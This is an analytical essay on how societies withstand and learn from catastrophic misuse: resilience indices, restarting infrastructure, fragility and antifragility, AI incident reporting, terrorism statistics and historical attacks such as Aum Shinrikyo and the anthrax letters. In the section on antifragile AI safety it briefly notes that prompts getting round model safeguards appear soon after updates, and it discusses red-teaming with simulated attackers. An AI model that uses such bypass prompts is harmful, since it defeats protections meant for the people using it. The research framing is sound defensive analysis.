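Fraud suits the cycle unusually well because thefts are frequent, most victims report them, and nearly all victims survive. Each round gives banks thousands of cases to learn from. A society might not get a second chance after an engineered plague, so it would have to find its weaknesses beforehand, through exercises, laboratory tests and failed attacks.

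### Measuring resilience before a disaster

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 found that efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) repeats one of the report's reasons for the shortfall, which is that individual organisations tend to invest too little because the benefits are spread so widely. They are like the café owner who won't pay for ventilation that mainly protects other people.

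*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure a country's resilience in advance, using three groups of indicators.

| Group | What it covers | Examples for cyberattacks | Examples for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that expose a society to harm | Reliance on digital services | Population density, public health, presence of extremist groups |
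| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering straight after a shock | Incident response, how widely organisations install software repairs | Emergency services, stockpiles of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce the danger | Training of security staff, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, planning for health emergencies |

In a first trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score because they had neither an agreed ideal nor comparable results for other countries against which to judge whether Australia's performance was adequate. They still identified gaps, including in stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies and in the government's own adherence to good cybersecurity practice. For biological risks they could draw on the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by preparedness, but they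 found no cybersecurity index with usable detail.

A high score on that index doesn't guarantee a good response. The United States ranked first in the 2019 edition, just before Covid-19, and then recorded more deaths from the disease than any other country. An index can count laboratories and emergency plans, but it can't easily measure whether leaders will follow the plans or the public will trust them.

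Averaging can also hide a critical failure. A country that scored ten out of ten for power, communications, transport and hospitals but zero for food would average eight, even though its people would starve. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much weight each indicator should have or how the indicators affect one another. Some of the proxies are also imprecise. For example, one possible measure of a country's supply of security professionals is its number of users on the code-sharing site GitHub, but attackers use GitHub too.

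Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country. A country with strong cyber defences might need fewer restrictions. This approach makes sense for accidents and for attacks within one country, but someone in a well-defended country could use the less restricted model against a hospital in a poorly defended one.

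Simons and colleagues adapt the framework to companies that supply AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. They use sixteen indicators to assess whether a company's decisions make the society around it more or less resilient, and they tried these on 21 of Microsoft's public documents. The documents were strongest where resilience also suits the company's product strategy, as with identity checks for agents, tests of what agents can do, and security products. They were weaker on fixed limits the company would not cross, emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed, and disclosure of incidents. The paper is inconsistent about rapid intervention. In the discussion, they report none in the documents, but their table of evidence lists automated tools that contain incidents and stop risky actions.

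The pattern fits a company that pays for resilience when customers want it, but evidence from one company can't establish the pattern across the industry. Simons and colleagues also stress that they measured only what Microsoft discloses, so the company may have undisclosed measures, and some documented ones may not work.

### Restarting the basic systems

After a very large attack, people first need food, communications, electricity and a government that still functions. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) point out in *The Rise of Resilience* that a society never returns exactly to its former state, so it is unclear how far it has to recover to count as resilient. After a catastrophe, they would already be impressed if key functions returned quickly.

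Different attacks disable different functions. A pathogen may kill power station operators or keep them at home, but it does not damage the stations. A cyberattack can disable the controls without harming the operators, and nuclear war destroys both equipment and people.

Electricity comes early in any recovery because so much else needs it, including the power stations. Most large ones can't start without an outside supply to run their pumps and fans. Grid operators therefore keep some plants that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to start the others step by step. Crews need telephones to coordinate this. Boin and colleagues note that the internet depends on the power grid, whose controls depend on the internet. If mobile phone masts have batteries for eight hours and crews need twelve to restore power, they will lose their phones with a third of the work left. Radios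 with their own power supply would solve this quite cheaply. Destroyed transformers are a harder problem, since manufacturers build the largest ones to order and a replacement can take more than a year.

A country with stored food has more time to recover, provided that somebody can distribute it. Suppose a country has stored enough for four months of normal eating and its next harvest is nine months away. On three-quarter rations, its people need 6.75 months' worth of normal food. Farms and imports would have to supply the other 2.75 months' worth, about 30 per cent of normal consumption over the nine months. A badly damaged food system could therefore keep everyone alive, but only with fuel for the lorries, fair rationing and enough order to prevent hoarding and theft.

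Rationing needs a government that people obey. Boin and colleagues observe that in a crisis it is never clear who among the many people involved should make which decisions. Governments can prepare by naming successors, keeping some of them in separate places, and giving local officials the authority to act if they lose contact with the capital. These arrangements cost little, but officials have to practise them.

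History offers limited reassurance about a global disaster. Boin and colleagues mention how quickly Chicago recovered from its great fire and San Francisco from its earthquake, but both cities had an undamaged country around them to send food, money and builders. New Orleans had the same advantage after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which forecasters had predicted, yet it recovered slowly. If an attack struck most of the world at once, there would be much less help from outside.

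### The fragile world hypothesis

Recovery may also be getting harder. David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball from Bostrom's urn, because harmless inventions can add up to a system too complex to keep running. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, systemic fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

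He starts with a system that needs every one of its N parts. If part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

A system with three parts that each fail in 1 per cent of years fails in about 3 per cent of years, and a system with fifty such parts fails in 39 per cent.

Farming shows how the number of parts grows. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and it could often borrow from a neighbour when something broke. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, internet access and software that runs on a distant server. If the server fails, a dairy farmer may not know what feed she has in stock, and her neighbours can't help because they use the same software.

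Substitutes may be less independent than they look. Carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, healthcare and manufacturing in which 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain.

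Firms spend less on reliability than would be best for society because, as with legal liability, they can lose no more than they own. Moderate spending can even add to the danger by making failures rarer, which gives people time to build more complex systems on a hidden weakness before a failure exposes it. By then they may be unable to go back, because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them have retired.

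Manheim states three assumptions behind his hypothesis. In at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, new technology must keep increasing efficiency while reducing robustness. Resources must not become so abundant that robustness is easy to maintain. And at least some weaknesses must stay hard to find. If any of these is false, so is the hypothesis, and he thinks the risk in farming is probably not yet critical. His phrase "continues indefinitely" also matters a great deal, because even a small constant risk approaches certainty over unlimited time, but he makes the more distinctive claim that the risk grows.

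Boin and colleagues write that modern systems are more tightly connected, so a failure in one can spread to others, and that people in prosperous societies may be the least prepared to manage without these systems. But they also write that modernisation has given societies better means of coping, and that city fires and smallpox epidemics no longer bring them to a halt. Neither Boin and colleagues nor Manheim measure which effect is larger. Manheim's examples show that hidden dependencies exist, but carmakers survived the loss of a pigment, and nobody has yet seen a whole economy fail because of one.

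The collapse Manheim describes requires no attacker, so neither better policing nor kinder motives would prevent it, but an attacker could exploit the same weaknesses. If each of the fifty parts in the earlier example had two independent suppliers, each failing in 1 per cent of years, and one supplier was enough, the system would fail in only about 0.5 per cent of years. But if all hundred suppliers bought from one factory, an attacker could stop the system by destroying that factory alone. Manheim recommends looking for such shared dependencies, reducing them where this is cheap, and prioritising research on technologies that make systems more resilient.

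## What antifragility is and what it would require

The carmakers that ran out of metallic paint after the 2011 tsunami learned that they all depended on one factory. Any that then found a second supplier was better protected than before. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* repeats the simplest examples from Taleb's 2012 book *Antifragile*. A glass does best when nobody disturbs it, a rock does about equally well either way, and the antifragile Hydra of Greek myth grows more heads the more it is attacked.

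### Losses and gains that accelerate

*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) gives a mathematical definition of antifragility, based on how fast losses or gains grow with the size of a shock. Suppose a system loses x² from a shock of size x. Two shocks of 10 cause a total loss of 200. A shock of 5 and one of 15 have the same average size but cause a loss of 25 + 225 = 250, because the extra damage from the larger shock outweighs the relief from the smaller one. If the system gains x² from each shock instead, the same spread in sizes raises the total gain from 200 to 250. If the loss is always ten times the size of the shock, both pairs cause a loss of 200.

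More generally, replacing two shocks of size m with one of m − d and one of m + d changes the total by 2d², whatever m is. A system is fragile if its losses accelerate in this way, and it can be antifragile if its gains do.

Taleb and Douady argue that if a fragile object is still in one piece, the harm it suffers must grow faster than the size of the shock. A coffee cup survives the earth's roughly 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day unharmed, but one large earthquake smashes it. If the damage were proportional to each earthquake's strength, the tiny ones would soon add up and break the cup.

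They formally define fragility as how much the expected losses beyond a breaking point, chosen by the analyst, grow when bad outcomes become more widely spread. To be antifragile, a thing must gain from a wider spread over a stated range of good outcomes and also be robust to the bad ones, so antifragility is not simply the reverse of fragility and takes at least two numbers to measure. Alexander's example is an option that costs $1 and lets its owner buy oil next year at today's price of $10. If the price stays at $10 or falls, however far, she loses only her dollar. If it is equally likely to go to $5 or $15, she either loses the dollar or makes $4, an average gain of $1.50.

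Testing whether losses accelerate doesn't require knowing how likely each shock is, which helps with misuse because nobody knows the probabilities. Taleb and Douady imagine a government that forecasts 9 per cent unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 per cent the deficit would be 75 billion, but at 10 per cent it would be 550 billion. The average of those two is 312.5 billion, so uncertainty about unemployment alone raises the expected deficit 112.5 billion above the forecast. A hospital could run the same test with casualties. If 50 extra patients delay treatment by an hour and 100 delay it by six hours, its losses accelerate.

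Gains from shocks also have limits. Lifting weights makes people stronger, but a 10,000-pound barbell probably won't, according to the reading notes *Antifragile* (2019). Suppose that the payoff from a shock of size x is x² up to a size of 12, and that anything larger destroys the system. Two shocks of 10 still bring a total gain of 200, but if the shocks are 5 and 15, the larger one destroys the system.

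Calling something antifragile means little unless we specify the system, the kind of shock and the range of shock sizes. *What is fragile?*, a blog post, raises this as an objection to the whole idea. Conservatives tend to think that individuals are fragile and that a civilisation's inherited habits are antifragile, while a progressive could reply that those habits make a society fragile when circumstances change. Both could agree that society should be antifragile and still disagree about everything it should do. The advice to be antifragile is more specific when applied to misuse, where the shock is an attack of a given kind and the gain is a reduction in later harm that exceeds the damage the attack does.

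### Gaining by learning

A system can gain from shocks through a fixed payoff curve or by changing after a shock, as the shop did when its owner bricked up the back door. *Beyond Resilience* (Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday, 2026) requires both kinds of gain before it calls critical infrastructure antifragile. Variation in the shocks has to improve performance on average, and the system as altered after a shock has to perform better against the same kind of shock than it did before. In the paper's invented example, the stress ε is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. Performance is initially 1 − 0.3ε², which averages 0.975, and becomes 1 + 0.2ε², which averages 1.017, after engineers adapt the system.

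For misuse, improvement after an attack matters more than improvement during it. A waterworks is unlikely to run better while under attack, but it may run better during the next one. Flowerday and colleagues also want the improvement to cover the whole class of attack, not just the one that prompted it. They contrast this with a spacecraft's heat shield, which protects the craft by burning away and leaves it no stronger. A country that gets through an epidemic by emptying its stockpiles likewise uses up its protection without becoming stronger.

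There is still little evidence that infrastructure can pass such a test. In data from an industrial control system, Flowerday and colleagues found that the disturbance shrank over successive periods of attack. They don't claim that the system had learned anything, because the attacks themselves may have differed.

If the burglar takes £40, the bricks cost £60, and the bricked-up door prevents thefts of £30 a year for ten years, the shopkeeper ends up £200 better off than if he had never come and she had left the door alone. If she had noticed the weakness herself and bricked up the door before he came, she would have been £240 better off. The burglary helped her only because she hadn't known about the weakness, and she could have learned about it more cheaply from an inspection.

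### When the whole gains and its parts do not

Taleb argues in his book, in a passage that *Book Review* (2013) reproduces, that if the Titanic had not sunk, shipbuilders would have kept building larger liners and the next disaster would have been worse. He also argues, according to Pearson's notes on the book, that each plane crash makes the next less likely, whereas each bank crash makes the next more likely. A plane crash rarely involves any other aircraft, and investigators can use what they learn to make later flights safer.

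The whole can also improve without any of its parts improving. Suppose five companies score 3 out of 10 for security and five score 7, and hackers bankrupt the weaker five. The average rises from 5 to 7, but no company has become more secure. A society that wants its surviving hospitals to be safer can't rely on a rising average and has to make sure that the hospitals themselves change.

Taleb's claim that the Titanic's dead "unarguably saved more lives than were lost" is open to dispute, because it depends on how many people would have drowned on a larger ship that nobody built. Even if he is right, the passengers never agreed to the exchange. *Antifragile by Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, another set of notes, records his wish for a National Entrepreneur Day to thank failed entrepreneurs for contributing to everyone's growth. But entrepreneurs choose their risk, hope to profit from it and can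 often start again, whereas patients in a hospital that hackers have shut down did not choose theirs.

The problem is worse when the part that fails is a city. Losing one city might lead a country to protect all the others, but the residents of that city would still be ruined. Learning from deaths that nobody managed to prevent seems blameless, but letting people die for the sake of the lesson is very different. A society can decently allow a part to fail only if it can replace it or compensate for the loss, as it can with servers, bank balances and perhaps companies.

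### Conditions for gaining from misuse

A society can gain from attacks only if small ones come before large ones. The LessWrong essay *the lethal reality hypothesis* gives the example of the immune system, which evolved because infections were frequent, individuals could survive them, and organisms with better defences reliably outcompeted the rest. Attacks on a society may not start small. Suppose that defenders need experience of ten small attacks before they can stop a large one, and that both kinds arrive at random. If small attacks are a hundred times as common as large ones, the chance that ten small attacks come before the first large one is 91 per cent. If they are ten times as common, it is 39 per cent, and if the two are equally common, it is one in a thousand.

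Small attacks prepare a civilisation for a large one only if they resemble it. Dealing with stolen bank cards doesn't teach anyone how to contain a biological virus. Hacking with AI may provide better preparation for later attacks, because the models improve in steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes dealing with the cyber threats that followed Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as crucial preparation for the next generations of models.

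The damage has to stay local so that unharmed places can help and learn from the attack. Suppose the harm from an attack is the square of the number of towns it disables at once. Ten separate attacks on one town each would do 10 units of harm in total, while a single attack on all ten would do 100. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) observe that oceans, deserts and mountains used to stop most disturbances from spreading, and that modern transport has weakened these barriers. They add that a calm record can hide this change. For example, financial firms became steadily more dependent on one another during the quiet decades before the 2008 crash.

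Somebody has to notice each failure and trace its cause. This is harder with misuse than with accidents, because a hacker may delete the records and a poisoning may look like disease. Aviation has a good system for accidents, and *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests borrowing two of its features for AI: keeping reports separate from legal liability, so that people have less reason to hide mistakes, and having an independent body investigate.

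Reporting of AI incidents is much less orderly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define and classify incidents inconsistently, which makes them hard to compare. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 incidents and concluded that in more than 93 per cent of them, basics such as monitoring and a response plan had been missing beforehand. That figure may exaggerate how common the neglect is, because the sample comes from a public database that probably omits many problems that better-prepared companies fixed themselves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that incident counts can also mislead. For example, the risk per use halves if reports double while use of AI quadruples.

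The lesson then has to reach every potential target before attackers can exploit it. Suppose an attack on one waterworks reveals a flaw in a thousand others, and half of those still exposed repair it each month. Imitators who need two months to copy the attack will find 250 exposed, and those who need six months will find about 16. One may be enough, so the slowest waterworks matter more than the average one. *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025) describes the usual compromise in computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected organisations privately, gives them a short time to repair it, and then publishes it.

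Acting on a lesson also takes spare capacity. Flowerday and colleagues point out that a plant may be able to keep running after an attack only because exhausted operators are using temporary workarounds. If the only spare engineer needs twenty weeks for each repair and attacks reveal a new flaw every ten, the list of unrepaired flaws keeps growing even though everyone is learning. People can run short of capacity too. *Existential Risk*, a study of psychological risk, reports that most people recover from disasters but that successive crises weaken their ability to do so.

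### Why ruin needs separate protection

A society could meet all these conditions and still be ruined while it learned. If the chance of ruin is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If the chance of ruin is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 90 per cent. Gains made along the way improve these odds only if they lower the yearly risk.

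Taleb excludes risks of ruin from trial and error. He and his colleagues write that people usually prepare for a disaster after they have had one, and that with ruin "such behavior guarantees extinction". By the time there is evidence that a risk of ruin was real, nobody can use it. They therefore want society to refuse any action with a suspected risk of ruin until there is scientific near-certainty that it is safe, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes it.

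Taleb and colleagues limit this rule to harms that can spread through the whole system and that have *fat tails*, meaning that a single event can outweigh all the others together. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, but human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Taleb and colleagues would weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way for small amounts of nuclear energy, because the harm from an accident would be local. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops because those can spread. Many scientists dispute that judgement about crops, but the distinction between local and spreading harm is useful without it. Taleb and colleagues were writing about the side effects of policies, but the distinction applies equally well to misuse, such as card fraud, which does local harm, or an engineered plague,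 which can spread.

Their argument goes too far when it treats the harm from ruin as infinite. A ban on some virus research might lower the risk of an engineered pandemic but raise the risk that no vaccine is ready for a natural one. If either pandemic could mean ruin, then banning the research and allowing it both have infinite expected harm, and the only way to choose between them is to compare the probabilities of ruin after all.

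They also argue that repeated exposure to a risk of ruin eventually makes ruin certain. This is true if the risk stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent for the first decade and halves every decade after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 82 per cent. The reduction would have to come from foresight, near misses or smaller disasters. Protection against ruin also has to work the first time, so a society can't rely on the process that improves its other defences. It needs the measures that earlier sections described, such as limits on access, pathogen-agnostic defences and stored food.

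### Attackers learn too

Jin and Lee give bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics as an example of antifragility. From the patient's point of view, the attacker gains. Human attackers can also learn from an arrest or a failed plot. In 1982, somebody in Chicago killed seven people by putting cyanide into Tylenol capsules. Drug companies then adopted packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it, but the killings also led copycats to tamper with other products.

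Society gains from attacks only if defenders learn more from them than attackers do. Suppose that 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and that after each attempt defenders cut this rate by a fifth while attackers raise it by a tenth. After ten attempts, the rate falls to 0.6 per cent. If attackers instead raise it by 30 per cent each time, it climbs to 3 per cent, even though defenders learn just as much. Defenders have some advantages, because they can share what they know openly while attackers have to hide, and because a lone attacker who dies or goes to prison takes much of his experience with him. These advantages are smaller when attackers can publish a working method or sell it as software.

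Splitting a society into many independent units is meant to keep damage local, but the units may share a weakness. Taleb and colleagues give the example of the nineteenth-century potato famine, when having many separate farms gave little protection because they all grew the same vulnerable crop. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a similar danger among financial firms that rely on outside suppliers' AI models. An update from one supplier can disturb a trading strategy, and firms whose systems behave alike can crowd into the same trades.

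Spreading lessons quickly can create such a weakness, because the fastest way to protect a thousand waterworks may be to give them all the same product. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. An attacker who controlled such an update could do worse. Telling everybody about the flaw and letting them repair it in different ways is safer, but slower and more expensive.

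Antifragility can also become an excuse for neglect. *Antifragile* (2013), another summary of the book, retells Taleb's example of wildfire. If foresters put out every small fire, dead wood builds up and the eventual large fire is worse. This example doesn't justify tolerating small attacks to save money on policing, because stopping one burglary doesn't make a later one worse. At most, a long quiet period may leave weaknesses unnoticed, and defenders can look for those by attacking their own systems, just as foresters can burn dead wood on purpose. A society can also prosecute every thief it catches and still study how he got in. Officials who say they are tolerating a harm in order to learn from it should be able to name who is recording the lessons and who has the money to act on them.

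### Antifragile AI safety

Jin and Lee want the developers of AI to adopt the idea. They object that developers commonly test a system before release and treat a pass as lasting, although users' behaviour changes and new attacks keep appearing. Prompts that get round a model's safeguards often emerge within days of an update. Jin and Lee describe developers as acting on a picture of the world that leaves out some rare disasters or makes them look less serious than they are. They call the resulting loss the *robustness gap*:

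Δ(t) = V(π*) − V(π†)

Here π* is the plan that would actually be best, π† is the plan that looks best to developers at time t, and V is how well a plan would do in the real world. As developers discover new attacks, they can correct their view of which plan is best. Jin and Lee define *regret* as the average gap so far between V(π*) and V(π†). A system is antifragile if its regret falls over time, and fragile if its regret rises. For example, successive gaps of 10, 8 and 6 give regrets of 10, 9 and 8.

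Jin and Lee also claim that disastrous gaps are inevitable in complex settings. The supporting theorem shows that in any world with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken picture that makes a disastrous plan look best. It does not show that developers must hold such a picture, so Jin and Lee have to rely on the record of surprise attacks, which is long but less conclusive than a theorem.

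Falling regret is an odd measure of antifragility, because regret would also fall if developers improved steadily by reading textbooks, without any shocks. To show that shocks had helped, one would have to compare the system with a similar one that had undergone fewer of them.

A more serious problem is that an average can hide a fatal shock. Suppose the gap is zero except for 1 in year 10, 2 in year 100 and 3 in year 1,000. The average is 0.1 after ten years, 0.03 after a hundred and 0.006 after a thousand, so the system looks safer at each date although each shock is larger than the last. If a gap of 3 is fatal, the system is destroyed in year 1,000 with a far better score than it had in year 10.

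*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves a related result for a simple control problem, in which a controller has to keep a quantity near zero while an adversary disturbs it. A controller's total regret can grow arbitrarily slowly even though its worst deviation has no limit. Conversely, the controller with the best possible limit on the worst deviation can have regret that grows steadily forever. This happens when the adversary holds the quantity slightly off target in a way that reveals nothing, so the controller never adapts. A human attacker could similarly steal a little at a time, so that defenders never see an event worth investigating.

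Jin and Lee want robustness as a safety net against ruin, rather than relying on learning alone, and would confine dangerous failures to simulations, isolated test networks and small early releases. This seems sensible, but people can simulate only the dangers they have thought of, and the argument for antifragility starts from dangers they didn't foresee. Jin and Lee acknowledge that attackers may adapt faster than developers correct their understanding of the risks, and that nobody yet knows how to shrink this gap reliably when disasters are rare.

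Nobody appears to have published a direct reply in 2026, but work on related questions has mostly claimed less. In *Position*, Sun, Wang and colleagues also model safety on the immune system and want it to be a continuous contest with simulated attackers, but they call their goal "resistant and resilient" AI. An earlier version, *R²AI* (2025), describes a "safety wind tunnel" for those attacks, along with models that respond at once and slower ones that check and reason. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) tests only whether groups of AI agents react to misleading or confusing inputs in ways compatible with later improvement, and does not claim that they improve.

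### Which parts of a society could gain

The conditions are easiest to meet where attacks are common, do little damage and are quick to investigate. The judgements below are rough, because nobody has measured all the conditions in any of these areas.

| Area | What helps people learn | What stands in the way | Realistic aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Thefts are frequent and small, and victims usually report them | Thieves change their methods | Antifragility |
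| Widely used software | One repair can protect millions of users | Users share the same flaws, and some repair them late | Antifragility to single flaws, robustness to attacks that spread |
| Power, water and hospitals | Operators can study attacks on single sites | Repairs are slow and staff have little spare time | Robustness and fast recovery, with some gain from small attacks |
| Engineered pandemics | Natural outbreaks and failed plots give some practice | One release could spread worldwide | Robustness |
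| Nuclear attack on cities | False alarms and thefts of material reveal weaknesses | A single success destroys a city | Prevention, and robustness in the rest of the country |

Whether a system can gain from a harmful event depends as much on the size of the event as on the field it affects. A banking system might gain from a thousand thefts and still not survive an attack that erased every customer's balance, so it needs offline copies of its records even if it becomes very good at catching thieves. A public health agency can improve through natural outbreaks and false alarms, even though the society it serves could never gain from an engineered plague.

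Taleb and Douady describe an arrangement that suits this mixture, in which an investor keeps 80 per cent of her money in something safe and takes large risks with the rest, so she can't lose more than a fifth. A society could similarly protect its food reserves, backup records, pandemic defences and the means to restart its power grid, and let people experiment and fail elsewhere. It would need to review this division regularly, because a new technology can cause a harm that used to stay local to spread.

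## How many people could and would attempt mass harm

How much protection a society needs against ruin depends partly on how many people would try to cause it. Terrorism is much rarer than it could be. Almost anyone can buy a kitchen knife or hire a lorry, yet most towns never suffer an attack with either. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who thinks the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He answers that most people don't want to commit it and are busy with other things. The article adds that people who do want to commit it rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon. If a technology supplied the expertise, society would depend more heavily on the scarcity of people who want to carry out such an attack.

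### The sizes of terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, examined a database of attacks worldwide since 1968. The 9,101 deadly attacks killed between four and five people on average, but the one on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749. Among the larger attacks, they found that the chance of an attack killing at least x people roughly follows a *power law*:

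P(at least x deaths) ∝ x^(−1.4)

Under this rule, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 25 times as rare. For every thousand attacks that kill at least 12 people, about 40 kill at least 120, and one or two kill at least 1,200.

Such a distribution has a heavy tail, which Taleb calls a fat tail. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if human height had such a tail, the United States would have nearly 60,000 people as tall as the tallest man on record and one as tall as the Empire State Building.

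In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked how surprising the New York attack was. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, which left a bombing with about 500 deaths as the largest. They fitted several curves to the remaining large attacks and used each curve to calculate the probability of at least one attack as deadly as New York's. Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended on how many deadly attacks there would be each year.

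| Assumed shape of the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | Forecast for 2012–2021, with 2,000 deadly attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 19% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 31% |
| Power law | 30% | 46% |

A more flexible version of the power law raised the historical chance to 35 per cent. All three curves fit the data plausibly, but their estimates differ because there have been too few large attacks to show which curve is right. Even the lowest estimate is too high for an attack of this size to count as a freak event. Clauset and Woodard got similar results using only attacks up to 1998, before any attack had been so deadly. A record without very deadly attacks is therefore weak evidence that the worst attack so far is close to the worst possible.

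No single attack between 2012 and 2021 appears to have killed as many people as the 2001 attack on New York. But one decade without such an attack can't refute a forecast of a 19 to 46 per cent chance of one, and that chance falls to between 4 and 12 per cent if there are only 400 deadly attacks a year.

A heavy tail doesn't by itself make civilisational devastation likely. If the power law held far beyond the data and there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, an attack that killed a million people would occur about once in 70,000 years. That figure mainly reflects the weapons terrorists have used so far, mostly explosives, fire and guns. Clauset and Woodard note that attacks with unconventional weapons have a heavier tail, but that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size. If such weapons became common, the power law fitted to past attacks would no longer apply.

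The estimates also treat attacks as independent draws from an unchanging process. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), which introduces the published debate, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard themselves doubt that the process stays the same in the long run. They add that their data already reflect the effect of past policing, because the deaths it prevented do not appear in them.

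### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill on a large scale and had unusual means to attempt it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world war was coming and that his followers would survive it. By the early 1990s the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, many more in Russia, great wealth and several trained scientists. Its members first released biological weapons several times, but nobody is known to have died. They then used the nerve agent sarin to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* counts over 5,000 people killed or injured in Tokyo, nearly all of whom survived.

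Both sarin attacks had local aims, despite the cult's apocalyptic beliefs. In Matsumoto, the cult targeted judges who were about to rule on a land dispute. In Tokyo, it wanted to disrupt a police raid it expected within days, and its members prepared the attack in a hurry. Money and scientific degrees did not make up for the members' lack of relevant experience. The cult's size did not lead to its early capture. Its neighbours had complained for years and it had already committed murders, but the police were slow to act against a registered religious organisation.

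The anthrax letters show almost the reverse combination of motive and skill. In autumn 2001, somebody posted envelopes containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

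If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of experience, legitimate access to the material and no accomplices who might betray him. But he doesn't seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Some of the letters warned that they contained anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin. The FBI thought he wanted to revive support for a vaccine programme he had worked on.

Aum wanted to cause mass harm but lacked the skill, while the sender of the letters had the skill but did not want to cause harm on that scale. Amodei fears that AI will combine the motive with the skill by giving expertise to people like Aum's members. An AI adviser might have corrected some of the cult's scientific mistakes, though it could not have given its members more time before the raid. It would have helped an expert like Ivins less, and he would have been dangerous mainly if his motives had been different.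 Vetting and supervision inside laboratories are the more obvious protection against such a person.

### A million people who could end civilisation

Two cases can't supply a yearly rate of attack, but *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* shows how much depends on that rate. If E people are able to end civilisation and each has a probability P of doing so in any given year, the chance that civilisation lasts at least y years is

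(1 − P)^(E × y)

When P is small, a civilisation's expected lifetime is about 1 ÷ (E × P) years. With a million able people and a yearly probability of one in 100 million for each, that is 100 years. The median is 69 years, because a few civilisations would last far longer and pull up the average. The chance of ending within the first five years is about 5 per cent.

To estimate E, Sotos searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques published over eight years. He found about 1.56 million different author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on at least five papers. With 180,000 able people and the same P, the expected lifetime would be about 560 years. He was estimating how many people could use some future technique, and accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms when he wrote. Some authors may have contributed only statistics, and publishing papers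 doesn't prove that someone could make a weapon and release it effectively.

Sotos has no direct measurement of P, but other kinds of killing offer a rough guide. Between 1999 and 2013, the United States had four or five mass public shootings a year in which at least four people died. In a population of about 300 million, that is roughly 1.5 a year for every 100 million people, close to the P in the example. Airline pilots are a less reassuring comparison, because doctors and employers have vetted them. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed passenger jets in Namibia in 2013 and in the French Alps in 2015. The world has roughly 300,000 airline pilots, so two such crashes in a dozen years means about one pilot in two million each year. At that rate, if a million people were able to end civilisation, one of them would do so after about two years on average.

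Both comparisons probably overstate P. Someone who wants to die, or to kill the people in one building, may not want to kill everybody, including his own family. The pilot figure also rests on only two events, in a period chosen to include both. Still, the comparisons make it hard to dismiss one in 100 million as absurdly high.

The absence of such an attack so far can't settle how many people would attempt one. Suppose that 10,000 people had been able to end civilisation for the last twenty years, which is 200,000 person-years without a catastrophe. A standard rule of thumb is that if nothing has happened in N person-years, we can exclude rates above 3 ÷ N with 95 per cent confidence. Here, that excludes only rates above about one in 67,000 per person per year. To exclude rates above one in 100 million, we would need 300 million person-years. That would take 10,000 people 30,000 years, or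 a million people 300 years, and the million would probably have ended civilisation by then if the true rate were that high.

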